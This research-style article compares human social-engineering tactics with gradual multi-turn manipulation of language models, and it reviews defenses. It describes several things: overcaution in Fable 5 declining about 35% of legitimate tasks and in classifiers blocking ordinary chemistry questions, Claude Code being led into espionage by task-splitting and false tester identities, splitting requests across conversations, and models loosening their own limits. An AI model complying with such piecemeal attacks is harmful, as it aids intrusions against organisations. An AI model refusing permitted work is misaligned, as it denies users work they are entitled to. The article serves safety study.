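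A social engineer can manipulate people gradually in two ways. One is to build a relationship through small favours and easy requests. *CAPEC-422*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods from the US non-profit MITRE, describes attackers who start with minor tasks because people who have done one are more likely to agree to another of similar type and effort. The other is to collect pieces of information that each seem harmless. For example, a caller might learn the accounts manager's name from a receptionist and hear from another employee that the manager is away until Monday. The caller can then ring a junior accountant and mention both facts to sound like an insider.

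The receptionist and the colleague answer because they can't see what their answers are for, not because they have become more willing to break a rule. The two forms overlap when one person supplies all the pieces. *Commitment and Consistency*, part of a guide to social engineering, describes getting a small piece of information first and working toward the whole, and attributes the method's success to the target's wish to stay consistent. But it could equally work because the target doesn't notice what the pieces add up to. The same ambiguity arises when a model produces harmful content at the end of a gradual conversation.

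### How often do social engineers work in steps?

Jones, Armstrong and colleagues, in *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks*, studied 86 real phone scams from articles and videos. Two researchers answered 34 questions about each call, such as whether the caller claimed to belong to a reputable institution. Each question belonged to one of five groups of persuasion principles, and a single yes was enough to count that group as present.

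| Principles | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Authority | 95.3% |
| Social proof | 90.7% |
| Distraction | 89.5% |
| Liking, similarity and deception | 75.6% |
| Commitment, reciprocation and consistency | 25.6% |

Foot-in-the-door requests belong in the last group, along with returned favours, so no more than about a quarter of the callers seem to have used them. The figure for social proof is less informative than it looks, because one of the questions behind it asked whether the caller stressed the benefits of complying, which has little to do with following what other people do.

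Jones and colleagues suggest that callers avoid doing favours because kindness from a stranger on the phone seems odd and could make the target suspicious. They also point out that phone scams often lead the target through several steps, and each step gives them another chance to discover the scam. Because they coded each call as a whole, their percentages don't show how many steps the callers used.

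*On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2018) did break attacks into steps. It took 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers and counted each interaction between offender and target as one step. Authority was again the most common principle, by a considerable margin. More steps used a single principle than combined several, although an attack could still use different principles at different steps. The scenarios were all successful attacks that social engineers had chosen to write about, so they can't show whether authority, or a longer chain of steps, made success more likely.

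Social engineers may often not need to start with a small request. *Psychological manipulation*, an article by Bullée for CREST, a British centre for security research, describes experiments in which strangers simply asked employees for things. Among employees with no training, 40% installed software when an unknown caller asked them to, and 59% handed their office key to a visitor. Yet in a survey of Dutch academic researchers, nobody expected to install the software and only 3% expected to give up the key.

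The key experiment was fairly small. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, by Bullee, Montoya and colleagues, 31 people posing as offenders visited 118 employees, and half of the offenders used authority to support the request. In the software experiment, the caller did first do the employee a small favour by warning them that their computer was in danger. A stranger can plausibly do this by phone, so it avoids the awkwardness that Jones and colleagues describe.

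### Where people and models differ

The first request can change a person's feelings, self-image and opinion of the requester, but for a model it changes only the conversation history. The table compares the conditions that matter most in research on people with what is known about models.

| Condition | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Same requester, no delay | Lowered compliance in one experiment and raised it in others | The normal arrangement in a chat, and compliance rose in both Wharton studies |
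| Payment for the first favour | Weakened the effect | The Wharton studies offered no payment |
| Self-image | Conflicting evidence that granting a favour changes it | Some models favour an answer labelled as their own, but this doesn't show a changed self-image |
| Memory between encounters | People remember earlier requests | None between separate conversations, unless the product saves notes |
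| Fatigue | Repeated requests can wear people down | No tiredness, although long histories can cause mistakes |
| Starting again after a refusal | The target remembers refusing | A new conversation removes the refusal |

The first row contains the strongest mismatch. Chartrand and colleagues found that people complied less when the same person made a larger request straight after a small one. Chats work this way by default. Pausing between messages doesn't change this, because the model receives the same input whether the next message comes after two seconds or two weeks, unless the text includes a date. If models responded as those participants did, a chat would be a poor place to try foot-in-the-door requests.

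A single conversation would suit door-in-the-face much better, since the technique stops working on people after a long delay. Jordan cites research showing that a change of requester also reverses the effect unless the first requester stays present. Three models were tested in both the Wharton experiment and Jordan's, and their results were nearly the opposite of what the human findings predict. All three complied more often after granting a smaller request, but none clearly complied more often after refusing a larger one.

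The two experiments used different kinds of target request, so this comparison is rough. The technique also works best on people when the request serves a good cause, and Jordan's requests for criticism of institutions did not. That could explain a weak door-in-the-face effect, but it doesn't explain why the foot-in-the-door sequence worked so well in a setting where it can backfire on people.

One possible reason is that a model has no goodwill for the first request to use up. To test whether models nevertheless imitate the human pattern, researchers could add a line to the second message saying that a different person is now typing, or that two weeks have passed. If models have learned this pattern from human writing, either line should make them more likely to comply with the larger request.

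The effects in models also tend to be larger. The experiments on people measure effect size with phi. On that measure, the 2026 Wharton result for commitment is about 0.38, and GPT-4o mini's 2025 results were 0.83 for the insult and 0.99 for the drug request. The 1966 experiment with the small safe-driving sign gives 0.59, which no later foot-in-the-door study on people has matched. For door-in-the-face, meta-analyses of studies on people put the correlation between 0.07 and 0.15. Jordan's results are about 0.37 for Opus 5 and −0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the effect was larger in both models but in opposite directions.

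These numbers don't show that models are more easily led than people. A group of a hundred people includes some who would agree to almost anything and some who would refuse whatever they were asked first. A thousand conversations with one model are more like a thousand copies of the same person. If that person is close to agreeing, a slight push can change nearly every answer, but it would change only a few in a mixed group. Both teams also chose requests on which at least one model wavered.

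The last row of the table matters most for misuse. A scammer whose target says no usually has to find someone else, and the first target may warn colleagues, whereas a chat user can open a new conversation. Someone collecting harmless-looking pieces can ask for each one in a new conversation, where the model doesn't know about the earlier requests, much as a scammer might call different employees who have never spoken to each other.

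### Do targets notice the tactic?

People tend to resist persuasion more once they recognise it. Jordan cites studies in which negotiators who detected a door-in-the-face tactic trusted the other side less. Training can help people recognise manipulation. In Bullée's experiments, employees trained to spot scams installed the software 17% of the time, compared with 40% for untrained employees, and gave up their keys 37% of the time, compared with 59%. The benefit disappeared when more time passed between the training and the attack. CREST therefore recommends regular training with new approaches, since repeating the same message can be counterproductive.

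Meincke and colleagues report that the reasoning models they tested also occasionally named a persuasion attempt before answering. In their example, a model that had been praised wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". They compare this to people becoming harder to persuade as they learn about a tactic, and expect persuaders to respond with subtler appeals.

Praise is easy to spot because it appears in the same message as the request and has no other obvious purpose. A foot-in-the-door sequence can consist of two plain requests, neither of which reveals the tactic on its own. To notice it, the model would have to compare the requests and infer why the user made them in that order. The same is true of door-in-the-face. This may be why none of Jordan's 5,400 replies after a refused larger request mentioned a tactic, though the models' reasoning might have.

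Naming a tactic also doesn't mean resisting it. A person can say "you're just flattering me" and still do the favour. A useful study would search the models' reasoning in both flattering and stepwise conversations, then compare compliance when the reasoning did and didn't mention a tactic. Even a clear difference might not mean that noticing the tactic led to the refusal, since a model might be more likely to look for manipulation when it is already inclined to refuse.

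### The case for and against "parahuman" models

Meincke and colleagues describe models as "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social persuasion in ways that resemble human behaviour, despite lacking subjective experience. A good argument for this is that compliance rose relative to the control prompt in all 21 combinations of model and principle, significantly in 19. Because the models came from three companies with different approaches to safety training, Meincke and colleagues conclude that language models in general are susceptible. A natural common cause would be human writing, which all the companies use for training.

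The claim is about behaviour, so models' lack of feelings or a social life doesn't count against it. Meincke made the same point to Knowledge at Wharton, calling it interesting that social cues worked on systems that "obviously don't have a lived or shared experience".

Jordan's results are the best evidence against the claim that models in general respond to influence as people do. If they did, a technique that works on people should usually push models in the same direction, but door-in-the-face worked on some models and backfired on others. Jordan concludes that human influence techniques carry over to models "one model family at a time". The type of output requested also seemed to determine whether the technique could work, and Jordan knows of no equivalent in people.

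After refusing a request, all nine models complied more when the next one was a scaled-back version of it. The technique depends on the same kind of concession in people. Jordan's results therefore support the view that models respond somewhat as people do but also have reactions of their own.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) makes a broader criticism. It accepts that models' answers match those of human participants in a variety of experiments, but argues that models cannot simulate human psychology in new situations too far from their training data. It also shows that models can differ substantially from one another. The argument about new situations doesn't count strongly against the Wharton findings, because people keeping to their commitments is a familiar situation for a model trained on human writing. It is a better reason not to assume that a model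 will respond like a person in a setting that people have never written about, such as a task shared among dozens of copies of itself.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fluent language can give a much stronger impression of a human-like mind than the evidence supports. The word "commitment" carries some of this risk because it usually refers to a felt obligation to follow through, which is a possible cause of compliance in people. The Wharton studies use the word for an arrangement of messages that raised compliance. The model could have been following its first answer as an example, without anything resembling an obligation.

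Several causes could produce the same rise in compliance, so finding that models, like people, comply more when a request comes in steps is fairly weak evidence that the same thing is happening. A better test is whether the effect grows and shrinks under the same conditions in both. For example, paying for the first favour should weaken it, and having a different person make the second request should strengthen it. The only condition that can be compared is an immediate second request from the same person, and there the match is poor.

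Meincke and colleagues overstate the case when they call the vulnerability "sociological, not technical". In their own 2025 study, changing only the wording of the control prompts could take GPT-4o mini from almost never granting the drug request to almost always granting it. A refusal that depends so heavily on wording has a technical weakness, even if social cues can also affect it. Psychology is still a good source of tactics to test on models, even if its explanations don't carry over.

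### Tasks split into innocent-looking parts

Documented misuse looks more like assembling individually harmless pieces of work than gradually getting a model used to complying. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the operational work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

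The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, which Anthropic described as "small, seemingly innocent tasks" (Fortune, 2025). The operators also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. MITRE ATT&CK, a public record of attackers' methods, lists both the division into tasks and the false identities among the ways the group got past Claude's safeguards.

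The attack succeeded mainly through concealment. Splitting it up hid its overall purpose, and the false identity made the visible parts seem acceptable. The identity was also persuasive because it gave Claude a reason to help. Anthropic calls this "social engineering" of the model, and the comparison with people fits. Jones and colleagues found that claiming to come from a reputable institution was one of the two elements phone scammers used most consistently.

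Splitting up the work probably wasn't enough to hide everything from Claude. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude both to divide up the attacks and to carry out the parts, and a copy that plans the division needs more information than a copy that receives one task. That may be why Anthropic describes role-play, rather than splitting, as the key to getting Claude to take part. The deception lasted long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

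OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a purer case of concealment. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious software from users apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups. The users then asked for components that also had legitimate uses, and probably combined them elsewhere. They spread the work over several accounts and returned to the same code in different conversations. OpenAI found no evidence that this gave them abilities they couldn't have got from public sources.

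The model refused the direct requests, so it could recognise the goal when a user stated it. The refusals don't show that its willingness changed, because the later requests were for different things. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the longer OpenAI report that includes this case, says that much of the threat activity OpenAI sees falls into a "gray zone", where the same request could come from an ordinary user or a criminal. OpenAI therefore looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. The patterns it sees can still be incomplete, because some groups use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, as *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes.

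Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the method used in the espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One Chinese-speaking group, whose members included two undergraduates, had a lead AI agent divide up the work and pass it to many other agents running in parallel. The group may have split the work mainly to go faster, and dividing up work isn't in itself evidence that anyone was hiding its purpose from the model.

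In two episodes in the same report, a user changed a request after Claude objected. The user, a Russian speaker who ran a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, had Claude help score a radio station's staff, partly on political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political criteria, the user gave them neutral names and kept the scoring, which is a plain case of concealment. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to attributing material to anonymous sources. This second episode begins with a refusal, as door-in-the-face does, but Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude accepted the revised version.

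None of these accounts describes a user who overcame a refusal by first getting a smaller request granted. This could still happen without appearing in them, because the companies publish notable cases that they have detected, and someone who gets a single harmful answer after one easy question would leave much less to detect than a campaign against 30 organisations.

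## What makes a model harder to move by steps?

A remedy for one cause of stepwise compliance may do nothing about another. If a model fails to recognise where a conversation is heading, a check has to cover the whole conversation. If the model keeps complying because it has already helped with earlier steps, training has to teach it to stop even after it has helped. Neither remedy works when someone spreads the steps over separate conversations, because only the company that runs the model can see them all.

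### Reading the conversation and the answer together

Anthropic guards its models with constitutional classifiers, named after the written rules, or constitution, that it uses to generate their training examples. An earlier version had one classifier for the user's messages and another that checked the model's replies without access to the messages they answered.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced that pair with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply as the model writes it, along with the conversation so far. This suits conversations that build gradually, where a reply may look harmful only when read with the earlier turns.

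Anthropic had testers look for methods that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk methods found | Found per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
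|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

These rates are based on very few discoveries. Testers found one high-risk method in 198,000 attempts, when the oldest system's rate would have produced about four, but that difference could be due to chance. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate, which is firmer evidence. But the questions and rewards changed between some rounds, and experts outside the bounty programme still found methods that worked broadly against the third system. The testers were also looking for any method that worked, so the benefit against gradual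 conversations in particular is inferred from the design.

The newest system first checks traffic with a probe on the model's activations, then passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The system adds about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Training a probe for this job is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. A conversation that turns harmful can begin with the same words as one that stays harmless, and ordinary training would push the probe toward 50% on that shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token t a weight in training:

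w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

Here z_t is the probe's harmfulness score in log-odds, averaged over 16 tokens, and the sum runs over the exchange. A token scoring +2 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −4. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score, with almost no penalty, and still learn to react when the conversation turns harmful.

Anthropic also has Claude judge its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each reply, which the model answers with a safety assessment and a priority for human review. With Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures come from a comparison with another model, so they can't show how many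 harmful conversations both missed. The assessment comes after the reply, so it is better at finding misuse than at preventing a particular answer.

If a gradual conversation makes a harmful reply look harmless in the model's activations, as Bullwinkel and colleagues argue, it could also mislead a check that relies on the model itself. A separate classifier won't necessarily do better just because it took no part in the conversation, since Llama usually still produced the harmful content when it received the earlier exchange as one block of text. Training the classifier on gradual conversations probably matters more.

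### Training a model to stop after helping

If a model's refusal training covers only opening messages, the model has not been trained to help with four requests and then decline the fifth. Multi-turn safety training adds conversations where that is the right response.

In *MUSE* (2025), attacks succeeded up to 24% less often after such training than after standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Scores on four tests of general ability did not fall significantly. The training conversations came from probing Llama 3 8B, but the gains carried over to a much larger Llama model and a Qwen model, so the training seems to have fixed more than weaknesses particular to Llama 3 8B.

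*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that read images as well as text, rewarding both safety and helpfulness. On one older model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the harmlessness score rose by 19% to 69.2%, and the helpfulness score by 32% to 82.1%. The rise in helpfulness is reassuring, because a model can look safe by refusing everything. But LLaVA's original safeguards were weak, so it had more room to improve than a newer model would.

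Many of these methods use a judge model or classifier to score replies during training. The model then learns any mistakes the judge makes, and it may learn to score well without becoming safer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) proposes rewarding the model only for whether its decision to help or decline matches a known label for the conversation. That removes the judge from training, but the labels still have to be correct. Its tests replay fixed scripts, so the user's messages don't change in response to the model's replies. Real users adapt, which the paper acknowledges as an open limitation.

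Training may not need whole conversations. *TRACE* (2026) trains on single requests and replies but tests against multi-turn attacks. One reason this might work is that safety training can be shallow, affecting mainly the first few words of a reply. A model that learns to recover after a bad start to a reply may also be better able to stop partway through a conversation.

Researchers can't tell from a lower attack success rate which cause the training addressed. Examples in which the model helps and then declines could teach it to break with its earlier answers, or equally to read the conversation more carefully. To find out which, they could test the trained model on conversations that end by stating the whole target request plainly and on conversations that never state it. If training helped only when the request was never stated, the likelier explanation would be that the model had become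 better at recognizing it.

### How the companies test conversations

A system card is a company's published report on how it tested a model. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, policy experts described a simulated user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model wrote that user's messages. A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. In a newer set of tests on influence operations, even partial help toward a harmful outcome counts as a failure. This rule is sensible for stepwise requests, where each piece of help may be small.

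The child-safety results show how much the setting matters. The last column adds Claude.ai's system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message.

| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.90% | 84% | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 88% | 96% |
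| Fable 5 | 100% | 88% | 98% |

The margins of error in the middle column are three to six percentage points, too wide to establish a ranking. A conversation gives a model more chances to fail than a single message does. But ten independent messages, each with a 99.9% pass rate, would all pass 99% of the time, not 84%, so the extra chances alone can't explain the gap. The simulated user's messages are presumably harder to judge, and the grading is different.

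The system prompt closed most of the gap without any change to the model's weights. It may help because it stays in the model's input throughout the conversation, although the tests don't isolate that effect. Developers who build on the model without such instructions get the weaker result unless other safeguards apply.

Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. Self-commitment doesn't easily explain the loosening, since a model that held to its earlier answers would have kept refusing. The loosening looks more like what Jordan found in several Claude models, which became more compliant after a refusal.

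OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harsher test. Automated attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. By the retry formula, a model that fails on 1% of attempts would pass a 100-attempt test only about 37% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training. This is better evidence than results from a replayed script, because the attackers were new to the model and could adapt to its replies. Still, a new attacker built by OpenAI may resemble the ones used in training more than an inventive outsider would.

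### Does reasoning before answering help?

There is a good argument that reasoning should make a model harder to move by steps, because a model that writes out its reasoning can consider the earlier messages together and work out what they amount to. OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models apply specific safety rules and resist attempts to get around them. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models.

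Reasoning is not enough to stop a model from being moved by steps, though. Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers, but it still relaxed some of its own limits. All three models in the second Wharton study also reasoned, and starting with a smaller request still made them more compliant.

Comparing new models with old ones doesn't establish how much reasoning contributes. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models reason, so having a reasoning step can't explain the difference, and OpenAI credits new training methods. A fair test would give one model the same conversations with and without reasoning. It would also include conversations with honest users, to check whether reasoning makes the model more likely to refuse them too.

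### Long chats without an intent to manipulate

Safeguards can weaken even when nobody is trying to get around them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions. It said that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

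A person in that situation isn't using a tactic, so a detector that looks for manipulation would find nothing. The model has to keep acting on what it learned about the person near the start. OpenAI's statement doesn't establish why models fail to do this. The early warning may affect the model less as the conversation gets longer, or the model may continue the tone of its own recent replies.

OpenAI has since changed both its models and its tests. By October 2025, it had built a test set of long conversations, selected because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. In May 2026, the company described further training to help models connect warning signs that emerge gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive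 conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses within a single long conversation improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others.

These figures are hard to compare. A score above 95% can't rise by 50%, so the later tests must have been harder or used a different measure. OpenAI gives no starting rates for the 2026 results, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also use conversations designed to be difficult, so they don't measure how often safeguards fail in ordinary long chats.

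OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, and it reports significant gains. The work on people in distress may also help against deliberate concealment, since both require the model to interpret later messages in light of earlier ones.

### Steps in separate conversations

However well a model reads the current conversation, it can't detect a warning sign that appeared only in an earlier one. OpenAI addresses this with what it calls safety summaries, short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. These notes restore part of the history that ChatGPT would otherwise lack in a new conversation. ChatGPT receives them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

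In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in a later, unrelated chat. In May 2026, the summaries covered only self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

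OpenAI already varies its cybersecurity safeguards by account. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, and the monitoring systems look at more context for them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the company can similarly disable a particular tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. Neither company publishes a measurement of how well account checks catch harmless-looking pieces of one harmful task. A company's checks also don't cover what someone does with other companies' models, which some of the groups in OpenAI's threat reports were already using.

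### What false alarms cost

Honest conversations also move from the general to the specific. Someone caring for an elderly parent may ask what a medicine does, then which other medicines it interacts with, then about a particular dose. Students and security engineers do much the same in their subjects. A detector that treats growing detail as a warning sign will flag many of these honest conversations.

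Because malicious conversations are rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags honest ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 malicious conversations and 9,999 honest ones. The share of its flags that are right is:

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for it may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The table shows two ways to improve on the example.

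| Detector | Malicious flagged | Honest flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Wrongly flags 1%, followed by an equally accurate second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Adding the second check helps a great deal, but it misses nine more malicious conversations. The figures in the last row also hold only if the two checks make independent mistakes. If both react to the same alarming word, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, which is a reason to combine different kinds of check.

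Long conversations also give a detector more chances to be wrong. If it has an independent 0.05% chance of wrongly flagging each message, it will interrupt about 0.5% of honest ten-turn conversations. Among the million conversations above, that would be about 5,000 false alarms instead of 500.

False alarms most affect people who work in sensitive subjects. The classifiers in the original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. Across all traffic, the refusal rate was 0.38%.

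The same thing happened with Claude Fable 5, which hands some flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators found Fable 5 declined about 35% of the tasks on one demanding test of long tasks, having flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic changed the biology safeguards in August 2026, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its testing. A cut that large suggests the earlier setting had caught a lot of harmless use.

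The usual tests for excessive refusal can miss problems that arise in long conversations. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's main test without a system prompt, and 0.34% on Claude.ai, but each request was a single message. A more relevant test would use harmless conversations that gradually become detailed. In Kramár and colleagues' study, even the probe they selected flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. When OpenAI introduced safety summaries, it checked ordinary chats and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, but everyday chats are the least likely to resemble an attack.

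How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. A second check by another classifier barely affects the user, while a ban can cut someone off from their work. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one in ten of those appealed, according to Anthropic's *System trust reporting*. That rate can't be applied to all bans, because people who appeal differ from those who don't, and the bans covered many kinds of violation besides harmful requests. If fewer than 1% of a detector's flags are correct, banning every flagged account would be indefensible, but using the flags to trigger a second check could still be worthwhile.
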